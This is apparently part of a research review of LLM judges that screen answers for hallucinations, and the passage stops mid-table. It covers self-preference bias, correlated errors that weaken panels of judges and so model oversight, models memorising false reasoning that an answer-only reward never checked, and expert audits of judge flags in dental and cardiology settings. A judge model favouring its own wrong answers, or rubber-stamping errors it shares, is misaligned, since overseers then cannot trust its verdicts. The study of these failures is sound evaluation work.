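A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error appears in its own turn instead of in a user's message. The average was 64.5% over 14 open models not trained for long reasoning. A model with that blind spot that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only 28.4% of the same errors in its own turn. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often correct the error but did not start to do so on their own.

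Tsui planted most of these errors so that he could separate a failure to use knowledge from a lack of it, so many were mistakes the tested model would not have made itself. He then checked errors that models had made and left uncorrected in mathematics and factual answers. When he presented these errors as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

This smaller result matters more for self-grading than the 64.5%. Around nine in ten of the models' natural errors still went uncorrected when they were attributed to another speaker. A model's commitment to its own earlier answer cannot explain those failures, but a false belief or an inability to solve the problem can. The models Tsui tested also had to correct the error without being asked to look for one, whereas a judge is explicitly told to check.

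A model also changes its answer less often when it can see what it said before. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final answer, sometimes adding advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when "xx" appeared in its place. With the first answer visible and no advice, it never changed its answer.

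This shows that seeing an earlier answer strongly influences a model's choice, but not that it makes the model's judgment worse. When the answer was hidden, Gemma had to choose again from scratch, and some of its changes came from random variation between attempts. The researchers had also set the difficulty so that about three quarters of the first answers would be right, which means that keeping the first answer would usually be correct.

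*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether starting a new session helps a model catch errors in its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Five errors were added to each, and automated sessions then reviewed them.

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Errors found (recall, %) | Findings that were real planted errors (precision, %) | F1 (%) |
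|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Same session, first review | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| New session, text and original request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The new session did clearly better than a second review in the old session, but not significantly better than a single review there. The comparison with the single review is the one that bears on commitment. The evidence is weak in either direction. Song worked alone, excluded one run because its records could not be verified, and had no raw model output for the others. The errors were also planted, so the model had never argued for them in the earlier conversation.

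When a pre-screen sends each answer to the judge as a new request, commitment to an earlier turn does not explain the errors the screen misses.

### Recognising and preferring one's own text

A model can still favour its own text when judging it in a new conversation, because the text is the same. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to judge news summaries and to tell their own summaries from others. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. This correlation made self-recognition the leading explanation for self-preference, but it did not establish that one caused the other, since a third factor could increase both.

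It was also unclear how much of the preference was unjustified. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that the early tests did not compare a judge's choices with an independent measure of quality. A model that writes the better summary nine times out of ten should prefer its own that often.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by using mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, whose answers can be checked. According to a summary in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), stronger models preferred their own answers more, but largely because those answers were better. The remaining, harmful cases are those in which the judge's answer is wrong and the other one is right.

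Roytburg and colleagues reran this experiment and published the figures for the harmful cases. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-32B voted for its own wrong answer over a right one with an average probability of 67.6%, compared with 52.8% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing at random would give 50%, so these figures are less alarming than they look.

Because many tasks have no answer key, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared each judge in *Beyond the Surface* with a "gold" judgment, the combined verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score is the share of comparisons that a judge awards to its own answers minus the share that the gold judgment awards to them. They showed each pair of answers in both orders because judges often favour an answer for its position.

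One comparison pitted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. Qwen received 52.3% of the wins when it was the judge, 50.0% when Llama was the judge, and 54.5% under the gold judgment. Qwen therefore slightly underrated its own answers, even though it rated them higher than Llama did.

Other models had large positive scores. Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training reached 25.6 points in one pairing, while its instruction-trained version scored 0.2. The DBG score also fell as model size increased, from 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to 2.1 for the 14B version. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend larger models as judges.

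The gold judgment matches human judgment only moderately well. People who compared 100 pairs of answers gave the larger model 63% of the wins, close to the gold judgment's 66%, but they agreed with the gold judgment on only 74 pairs. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would agree on about 54, so the kappa is roughly 0.43. The gold judgment may be reliable enough for an average over many pairs, but its verdict on any single pair is much less certain.

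The DBG score also doesn't distinguish guessing from self-preference. Suppose a small model's answer should win 8% of the time. If the model picks winners at random, its own answer will win 50% of the time and its DBG score will be 42 points, even though it has no preference for its own text. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct received almost exactly this score.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

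Roytburg and colleagues built a control for this problem. They took the cases in which a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the rival's, and asked the judge to choose again. For a question x, with s as the probability of a vote for the first answer over the second, the difference is

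Δ(x) = s(own worse answer, rival's answer) − s(other model's worse answer, rival's answer)

A judge that guesses on hard questions will vote for both worse answers equally often, so the average difference will be zero. A positive average means that the judge favors its own bad answers. The test covered nine datasets and 16 models, and its results reverse the finding about size. The table shows the results for the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, with the middle column calculated by subtraction.

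| Size of Qwen2.5 judge | Votes for its own worse answer (%) | Votes for other models' worse answers (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6 | 32.7 | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |

The smallest model shows no self-preference because it is guessing. The largest model, at 32B, makes far fewer mistakes overall, but about twice as many when judging its own answers as when judging other models' answers. The two studies' recommendations can therefore both be right. The 32B model judges its own answers more accurately than the smallest model does, but its accuracy would also improve the most if it judged other models' answers instead.

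It is harder to say how much of the measured bias remains overall, partly because the paper contradicts itself. Its introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, and its conclusion leaves 10.4% for real bias. The abstract instead gives 89.6% as the share of self-preference found in the results that remain statistically significant. The published figures for each model fit the version in the introduction and conclusion. About half of the results lose their significance under the control.

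The 10.4% is an average of percentages, which obscures large differences between models. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points, while Llama-3.2-3B disfavoured its own by 12.6, which counts as a reduction of 167% and pulls the average down. Averaging the 11 models' percentage reductions on MMLU suggests that 6.5% of the original bias remains, but comparing the average biases in points gives 14% (6.9 of 49.1). The original bias figure also includes all the coin-tossing, so differences in points are more useful than percentages of it.

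The control reversed the result on news summaries, where Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' worse summaries, with GPT-5 judging which summary was worse.

The bias held up best on TruthfulQA, the dataset closest to hallucination. Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own worse answers 38.4% of the time and for other models' 26.7% of the time. The rates were 37.6% and 28.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 28.9% and 16.6% for Gemma-2-9B. The remaining differences of 9 to 12 points are statistically significant. The labels came from the same three gold judges, not from people, so some of the "worse" answers may have been true.

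A false belief could produce such a difference without any self-preference. A judge that wrongly chose option B might vote for B over another model's wrong answer, C, because it takes B to be correct, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. Since both answers now reached the same wrong conclusion, this supports self-preference, at least for the models that show a difference.

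### Hiding the author and changing the label

If a judge favors familiar wording, rewriting all the answers in one style should reduce the bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in an "attractive" style. The DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. They report that the rewriting had little effect on the meaning, but it could have made the two answers closer in quality, which lowers the DBG score of a judge that guesses.

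Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to hide authorship with smaller changes, by paraphrasing and replacing words with synonyms. Roytburg and colleagues reran this setup, which uses reading-comprehension questions. Under the control, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed no preference for their own wrong answers, and Llama 4 Scout showed a preference of 6.5 points, so it is unclear how much bias the rewording could have removed.

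Chae and colleagues had models judge selections of prewritten text, so that no judge could recognise its own phrasing. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality and three other qualities, without knowing which model had made them. The choices still differed enough between models for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

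Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average, but other judges also gave high scores to the selections of some of these models, especially Kimi K2.6. Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. When they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, self-preference was 0.003 points on the seven-point scale, effectively zero. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, which was not significant in an analysis that let the effect vary by judge.

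This counts against the idea that models favour what is familiar to them, but not decisively, because that idea is mainly about wording and the experiment deliberately removed wording as a factor.

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers told the judge that a selection was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model", and in half of the cases this was untrue. The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the true source of the selection had no significant effect. Most judges both raised their scores for "own" and lowered them for "other", but Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them for "own" and GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other".

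In a smaller test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores. Neither test had right and wrong answers, so the label's effect on judgments of truth is unknown. Leaving the author's name out of the prompt is still an easy precaution, and the Helsinki study's printed instructions already left it out.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of giving a single overall verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. They also found that more capable models often showed as much self-preference as weaker ones, or more, in line with the Qwen results above.

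They measured the bias on pairs of equally good answers, meaning pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each score was the average of ratings from two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those ratings typically differed by 0.54 points, so many of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal. When a strong and a weak model get the same noisy score, the strong model's answer is more likely to be the better one. Some apparent self-preference in strong models may therefore be good judgment.

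Asking a judge to reason before it votes has less support. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that this reduced harmful self-preference, but with the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and the bias tended to rise in Qwen models.

### Choosing between two answers and judging one

In almost all of these experiments, a judge chooses the better of two answers, whereas in a pre-screen it decides whether a single answer contains a hallucination. The same bias can produce quite different results in the two tasks.

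Suppose a judge privately scores answers from 0 to 10 and accepts those that score at least 5. It gives its own false answer a 4 and another model's true answer a 3. In a pairwise test, it wrongly prefers its own answer, but as a pre-screen it correctly flags that answer. Another judge gives its own false answer an 8 and the true one a 9. It correctly prefers the true answer and would pass a fairness test, but as a pre-screen it accepts the false one.

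A pairwise bias therefore cannot be converted directly into lost recall. If the 9 to 12 points on TruthfulQA carried over unchanged to recall, a judge that caught 70% of other models' hallucinations would catch about 60% of its own. That drop would matter, but the choice of prompt can lower recall more, as it did for Llama in the Helsinki study.

The ratings that Chae and colleagues collected are closer to a pre-screen because each judge saw one selection at a time, but the selections were neither true nor false. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) asked models to judge whether their own answers were right or wrong. Stricter ways of checking caught more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. When the models then revised the rejected answers, they made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. These results show how poorly models check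 themselves, but testing whether authorship is to blame would require the same models' verdicts on comparable answers by others.

The Helsinki labels allow such a comparison and show no clear leniency, but the study was too small to detect a modest effect. Detecting a drop in recall from 70% to 60% with the usual 80% power would require about 350 hallucinations from the judge and 350 from other models. Neither self-grading model in Helsinki produced half that many of its own. The two groups would also have to contain the same mistakes. Otherwise, a judge could do worse on its own errors simply because it doesn't know the facts.

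### False claims that a model learns from itself

Of the remedies tried so far, only a better-informed grader would work against a false belief. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) describes one way a model can acquire such beliefs. In a common form of training, a model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and an automatic check covers only the answer. If the answer is correct, the training makes the whole text more likely in future, including any false statements in the reasoning. In the paper's illustration, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after reasoning that places the mountain in Arizona.

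They trained six open Qwen and Olmo models on questions from TriviaQA and from QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles and stories. For each training question that a model got right in some attempts and wrong in others, they picked one correct attempt at random. GPT-4.1-mini extracted a factual claim from that attempt's reasoning and checked it against the original story or web sources. They tracked the false claims as hallucinations.

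GPT-4.1-mini then turned each false claim into a multiple-choice question, with the claim and three plausible distractors as the options. Atmakuru and Goyal tested saved versions of the model from different points in training on these questions. Their memorisation score is the average rate at which later versions chose the false claim, minus the rate for the last version saved before the model was trained on that claim.

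This score rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. Training could also raise the score by making a model more decided in general, so as a control, the researchers collected false claims in the same way from the models' reasoning on questions not used for training. The score for these claims rose by 0.17 points on average. GPT-4.1-mini probably mislabelled some claims in both groups, so mislabelling is unlikely to have caused the gap.

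Models memorised claims they later retracted in their reasoning about as strongly as claims they did not retract. The effect was largest for the hardest questions, probably because the training method gives more weight to a correct attempt when most attempts at the same question fail.

One variation resembles a judge's situation. The researchers replaced a distractor with "None of the above", which was now the right choice. The models chose "None of the above" about 27% of the time on QuALITY and 32% on TriviaQA before training on the false claim, and 19% and 26% afterwards. They had become less likely to reject a set of false statements that included one of their own.

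These findings support the false-belief explanation only in part. They show that a model's false statement can become more firmly established in later versions of that model, where starting a new conversation or changing the wording would not remove it. But choosing a false claim from a list differs from approving it in an answer. Atmakuru and Goyal partly acknowledge this when they caution that their test does not measure how often models hallucinate in free text. The claims also came from reasoning that led to correct answers, while a benchmark builder looks for wrong answers. The rise of about five points is modest, so most of a model's false beliefs presumably have other origins.

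Researchers could test directly whether false belief causes a model to accept its own errors by having the saved versions from just before and just after the training step grade the same answer containing the false claim. If it does, the later version should accept the answer more often, and the difference should disappear when both versions receive a source that contradicts the claim.

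## Five judges on the same answers: screening with other models

An outside judge can catch a generator's factual errors only if it does not make the same ones, and a benchmark builder rarely knows in advance which judges will meet that condition. One way to look for such a judge is to run several on the same answers. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* while building a model that coaches dental hygiene students by reading a clinical scenario and a student's response, then giving feedback.

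### One set of responses, five flag rates

The team trained two generators, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on coaching examples that Claude Sonnet 5 had written. Each generator then responded to the same 200 new scenarios, and five judges read all 400 responses. No judge had written any of the responses, so this is not self-grading, although two of the judges, Granite-4.2-30B and Qwen3.8-27B, are larger relatives of the generators.

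The judges had to decide whether each response contained a hallucination, meaning a claim presented as fact that is invented, lacks support in the scenario, or adds unknown details about the patient. General clinical knowledge did not count as a hallucination. For this decision, they saw the scenario but no reference answer.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's responses flagged (%) | Granite-4.1-8B's responses flagged (%) | Total flags | Flags shared with another judge (%) |
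|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.0 | 21.5 | 121 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.0 | 17.0 | 74 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.0 | 15.5 | 69 | 88 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 14.0 | 11.5 | 51 | 96 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 4.5 | 3.5 | 16 | 81 |

GPT-6.1 Sol flagged almost nine times as many of Qwen3-8B's responses as Granite-4.2-30B did. The lowest flag rate, 3.5%, came from a Granite model judging a Granite model's responses. However, that judge flagged only slightly more of Qwen3-8B's responses, and DeShong and colleagues found that no judge met their criterion for favouring its own family.

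The choice of judge would change both the size and the content of a benchmark. Screening with GPT-6.1 Sol alone would yield 121 items and screening with Claude Sonnet 5.5 alone would yield 69, with 56 responses in both sets. Qwen3-8B would account for 64% of the items in the GPT-6.1 Sol set and 55% in the Claude set. A reader of the GPT-6.1 Sol set would conclude that Qwen3-8B hallucinates nearly twice as often as Granite-4.1-8B. The other four judges put the two generators within 3.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

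A builder could not correct for this by treating GPT-6.1 Sol as uniformly strict. DeShong and colleagues also tested versions of the generators trained on fewer examples. On one such version of Granite-4.1-8B, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged fewer responses (12%) than Qwen3.8-27B did (17%).

### Why shared flags do not settle who is right

GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 responses that none of the other four judges flagged. It may have found hallucinations that they missed, or it may have flagged sound responses. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which, because no dental hygiene expert has graded the responses.

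To see how much depends on those 39 responses, suppose that all 92 responses flagged by at least two judges contain hallucinations and that, of the rest, only these 39 might.

| | If the 39 contain hallucinations | If the 39 are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 68% |
| Recall of GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 89% |
| Precision of Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 88% |
| Recall of Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47% | 66% |

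The flags are the same in both columns, but GPT-6.1 Sol is the more precise judge in one and the less precise in the other. The assumption about the 92 could also be wrong, because two judges can make the same mistake. Any of the 241 responses that no judge flagged could contain a hallucination.

The share of flags that another judge confirms therefore depends partly on how often the other judges flag responses, so it is not a measure of precision. The four other judges flagged 120 of the 400 responses between them, so if GPT-6.1 Sol had flagged responses at random, they would still have confirmed about 30% of its flags.

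Responses that hit the length limit give some evidence about the judges' recall. Across two of the training conditions, 35 of Qwen3-8B's responses hit the limit, and nearly all of them had drifted into repeated, unrelated or fabricated text. Claude flagged 18 of the 35, GPT-6.1 Sol 17, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 8 each, and Granite-4.2-30B only 2. Repetition is not a hallucination under the study's definition, so a perfect judge might not flag all 35, but Granite-4.2-30B's low flag rate probably reflects some missed hallucinations. These responses provide little evidence about the 39 flags that only GPT-6.1 Sol raised, because just three of those flags fall on responses that hit the limit.

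### Any judge, a majority or all of them

A builder can combine the judges' verdicts instead of choosing one judge. They might keep every answer that at least one judge flags, only those a majority flags, or only those all of them flag.

Of the 400 dental responses, the first rule would keep 159, a majority rule between the low forties and 71, and a unanimous rule at most 7. DeShong and colleagues do not publish exact counts for the last two rules, but their flag totals and the rates at which pairs of judges agreed imply these limits.

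The judge that flags most often largely determines which responses the first rule keeps, since GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121 of the 159. The most lenient judge limits the unanimous rule, which can keep at most the 16 responses that Granite-4.2-30B flagged. Adding one very lenient judge to a panel can therefore empty a unanimous benchmark, whether or not that judge is accurate.

The rules also change the error distribution. In the first section's hypothetical set of 10,000 answers, the pre-screen catches 90% of wrong numbers, 60% of wrong names and 20% of misconceptions, and flags 4% of sound answers. Suppose five judges each have these rates and err independently.

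| Rule (invented example) | Hallucinations flagged, of 2,000 | Sound answers flagged, of 8,000 | Misconceptions among the flagged hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1,280 | 320 | 6% |
| Any of five | 1,861 | 1,477 | 14% |
| Majority of five | 1,362 | 5 | 2% |
| All five | 535 | 0 | Under 0.1% |

Misconceptions make up 20% of the hallucinations in the full pile. A majority vote removes almost all the false positives and finds slightly more hallucinations than one judge does, but it cuts the share of misconceptions from 6% to 2%. Voting finds more of the errors that each judge catches more than half the time but fewer of the errors that each judge usually misses, because most of the panel misses those too.

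If experts will read the flagged answers, the first rule is the best of the three. They would read 3,338 answers instead of 1,600, but they would find 581 more hallucinations, and the mix of errors would be closer to the true one. A majority vote makes more sense when nobody will check the labels, provided the builder does not use the result to describe which errors are common.

### Two judges that miss the same errors

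The table assumes that the judges miss hallucinations independently, so it overstates how many hallucinations a panel catches when it keeps every answer that at least one judge flags. Suppose two judges each miss 30 of 100 hallucinations. If their misses are independent, both miss 9 (30% of 30), and together they catch 91. If the second judge instead misses 24 of the 30 that the first one missed, together they catch 76, only 6 more than the first judge alone.

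For two judges that each miss a share m of the hallucinations, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. In the example, m is 0.3 and ρ is about 0.71. More judges do not necessarily solve the problem. If 20 of the 100 hallucinations repeat a falsehood that every available model has learned, no panel will catch more than 80, however many judges it has.

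Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one by Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. This avoids counting two accurate models as similar merely because both are usually right.

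On the Stanford leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by 2.2 percentage points on the Stanford leaderboard and 6.6 on the other. Accuracy mattered more on the Stanford leaderboard, where they estimated that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors 13.5 points more often than two average models. Models from different companies can also share errors. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer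 on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Accurate models may also share errors because of which questions they get wrong. They fail on fewer questions, and a larger share of those may have one very tempting wrong option or a faulty reference answer. When the reference is faulty, two models that both answer correctly would count as sharing an error, which would make a panel look worse than it is. Tempting wrong options are still a problem for a panel.

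Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, partly address the question of difficulty. Their measure of similarity compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on 65.3% of them by chance. If they in fact agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. (The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to the options, so it also registers how sure they are.)

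Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, so the trend does not depend on companies training new models from their own earlier ones. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, which suggests that difficulty explains little of the trend.

Both groups also examined how this affects judging. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. If a judge is wrong on half of the questions that a generator gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it will accept 30% of the generator's errors.

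Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without reference answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher marks. Even without a bias towards similar models, a judge would give higher marks to a model that makes the same factual errors it does, because it would grade those errors as correct.

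These studies rely largely on multiple-choice questions, where two models have few ways to differ. Models that write freely can produce a wider range of wrong answers, so they may give the same one less often. But a judge can still miss an error it would not have made itself if the error is plausible.

A panel can be substantially less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper infers from this that the models know the answers collectively. That inference is weak, because if the questions had four options each, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer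 98.7% of the time.

### Agreement among models and agreement with people

If judges share errors, their agreement with one another is poor evidence that they are right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this by measuring three kinds of agreement on the same items, each as an average correlation between pairs of raters. Five judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people had independently scored every answer.

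| What the raters scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On hallucinations, the judges agreed with one another about as well as the people did, but a judge and a person agreed only 66% as well as two people did. A benchmark builder who saw only the agreement among judges might take them for adequate substitutes for people. The gap between judges and people was much smaller on task quality, which Mukherjee and colleagues consider the one criterion with a verifiable answer.

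Hallucination seems out of place on the subjective side, since a claim's truth does not depend on who reads it. Agreement among the human annotators in the Indian study was also low, well below that of the two Helsinki annotators, who could search the web. Some of the gap between judges and people may therefore come from uncertain human labels, and the correlations cannot show whether the judges or the people were right more often.

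Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether a larger panel of judges would agree more closely with people. They left out one person at a time and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two people. On hallucinations, the correlation with that average was about 0.29 for a single judge, 0.41 for the average score of all five judges, and 0.44 for the person left out. (The paper reports angles, which are converted to correlations here.) Each added judge helped less than the one before, and by extrapolation an unlimited panel of such judges would level off at about 0.43.

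The data show that extra judges bring diminishing returns, but they don't firmly support Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion that no number of these judges would match one person on hallucinations. The final gap is only about 0.01, and it relies heavily on extrapolating from five judges. The extrapolated gap is larger on linguistic acceptability, about 0.03. On task quality, two judges were enough to match a person.

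Judges' preference for answers from their own model family did not explain the gap between judges and people. In a second dataset, of health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, three models answered every question, and two of them belonged to families that also included judges. Mukherjee and colleagues compared how far a judge rated its own family's answer above or below the other answers to the same question. They subtracted the corresponding differences in the ratings by people and by the other judges, so that a better answer would not count as favouritism. The remaining difference was at most 0.035 standard deviations, well within chance. The test covered only two families and used ratings of clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, so it does not rule out an own-family preference when judges look for hallucinations.

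The same dataset gives another reason not to rely on company names when choosing a panel. Each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar scores combined models from different companies. The closest pair was a Qwen3 model and GPT-4o, with a similarity of 0.72. The most similar pair from a single family, two Qwen3 models, came fourth with 0.50. Kim and colleagues found that a shared company makes errors more alike, but a panel drawn from five companies can still contain judges that mostly repeat one another. Comparing the judges' misses on a human-labelled sample is a better test of independence.

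Users can also act as a screen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with its predecessor on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Users probably miss different errors than a panel of models does, but they can report only the errors they notice, and OpenAI cautions that these conversations do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often because they made more claims. The card's section on hallucinations does not explain how OpenAI decided which claims were false, or whether people checked those decisions. In a separate test on ordinary conversations, OpenAI measured a rise in fabricated facts, but it suspects that removing personal details from the conversations produced false positives.

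## A cardiology audit: what experts find among flagged and accepted claims

The dental hygiene study had no expert labels to check its judges' flags against. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had people examine every flag a judge raised. A clinician also read a sample of the claims the judge had accepted.

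The study used 160 questions about four guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). Of these, 100 describe a patient and 60 ask for facts such as a treatment threshold. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences, with instructions not to hedge. GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into single claims, compared each claim with five passages retrieved from the guidelines, and marked it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. The system flags only refuted claims and accepts the rest. This is not self-grading, because GPT-4.1-mini did not write the answers, although both models come from OpenAI.

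Masimov and colleagues ran the experiment three times. In each run, GPT-5.4 wrote one answer per question, and GPT-4.1-mini checked it under four different retrieval settings. These 1,920 checks produced 606 flags.

### Fewer than half of the flags were right

The audit sorted the 606 flags into four classes. A hallucination here is a claim that contradicts the guideline text the team had collected.

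| Class | Meaning | Flags | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | The claim contradicts the guideline text | 284 | 46.9 |
| Judge error | The claim agrees with the guideline text | 235 | 38.8 |
| Conflict between sources | Another source supports the claim, and the guideline text does not directly contradict it | 50 | 8.3 |
| Version mismatch | The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6.1 |

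Anyone who took the flags at face value would therefore report about twice as many hallucinations as the judge had found.

The precision of 46.9% depends partly on the definition of hallucination. A doctor who wants current advice would probably count a claim from a superseded guideline as wrong, and including the 37 version mismatches raises precision to 53.0%. Under reference faithfulness, the 50 conflicts between sources would also count, because the guideline text does not support those claims, and precision would rise to 61.2%. The 235 judge errors are false positives under all three definitions.

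Counting repeated flags, by contrast, makes the judge look more precise. Many of the 606 flags repeat a claim that was also flagged under another setting or in another run. Masimov and colleagues grouped the flags into 160 distinct claims, of which 59 (36.9%) are hallucinations. The judge flagged each real hallucination 4.8 times on average and each sound claim in the judge-error class 3.1 times. A benchmark builder who wants to include each error only once should expect the lower figure of 36.9%.

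GPT-5.4 rewrote the flagged claims before an expert could discard the false positives, and 15 of the 75 distinct claims in the judge-error class became wrong as a result.

### How the search changes what the judge flags

The four settings differ in how the system searched the guidelines. One used large passages, so that a whole table of recommendations formed a single passage. Another used small passages, so that each recommendation was its own passage. The other two also used small passages, but restricted the search to the correct guideline or to the correct section of it. The correct section was known because the questions had been written from particular sections.

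Recall in the table is the share of the 59 distinct hallucinations that the judge flagged. The single-run figures are averages over the three runs.

| Retrieval setting | Flags | Precision (%) | Recall, one run (%) | Recall, three runs combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 141 | 44.7 | 35.6 | 71.2 |
| Small passages | 154 | 46.8 | 37.9 | 71.2 |
| Small passages, right guideline | 157 | 45.2 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
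| Small passages, right section | 154 | 50.6 | 41.2 | 79.7 |

Searching only the correct section gave the best precision and recall. But precision differed by about six points between the best and worst settings, which could easily be due to chance with around 150 flags per setting.

The settings differed more in which claims they flagged. Only 31 of the 59 hallucinations were flagged under all four settings, and 13 were flagged under only one. The judge was given the same answers each time, so the difference must come from the passages it was given or from its own inconsistency. A benchmark builder can require a minimum number of settings to agree.

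| Settings that flagged the claim | Distinct claims to review | Hallucinations among them | Precision (%) |
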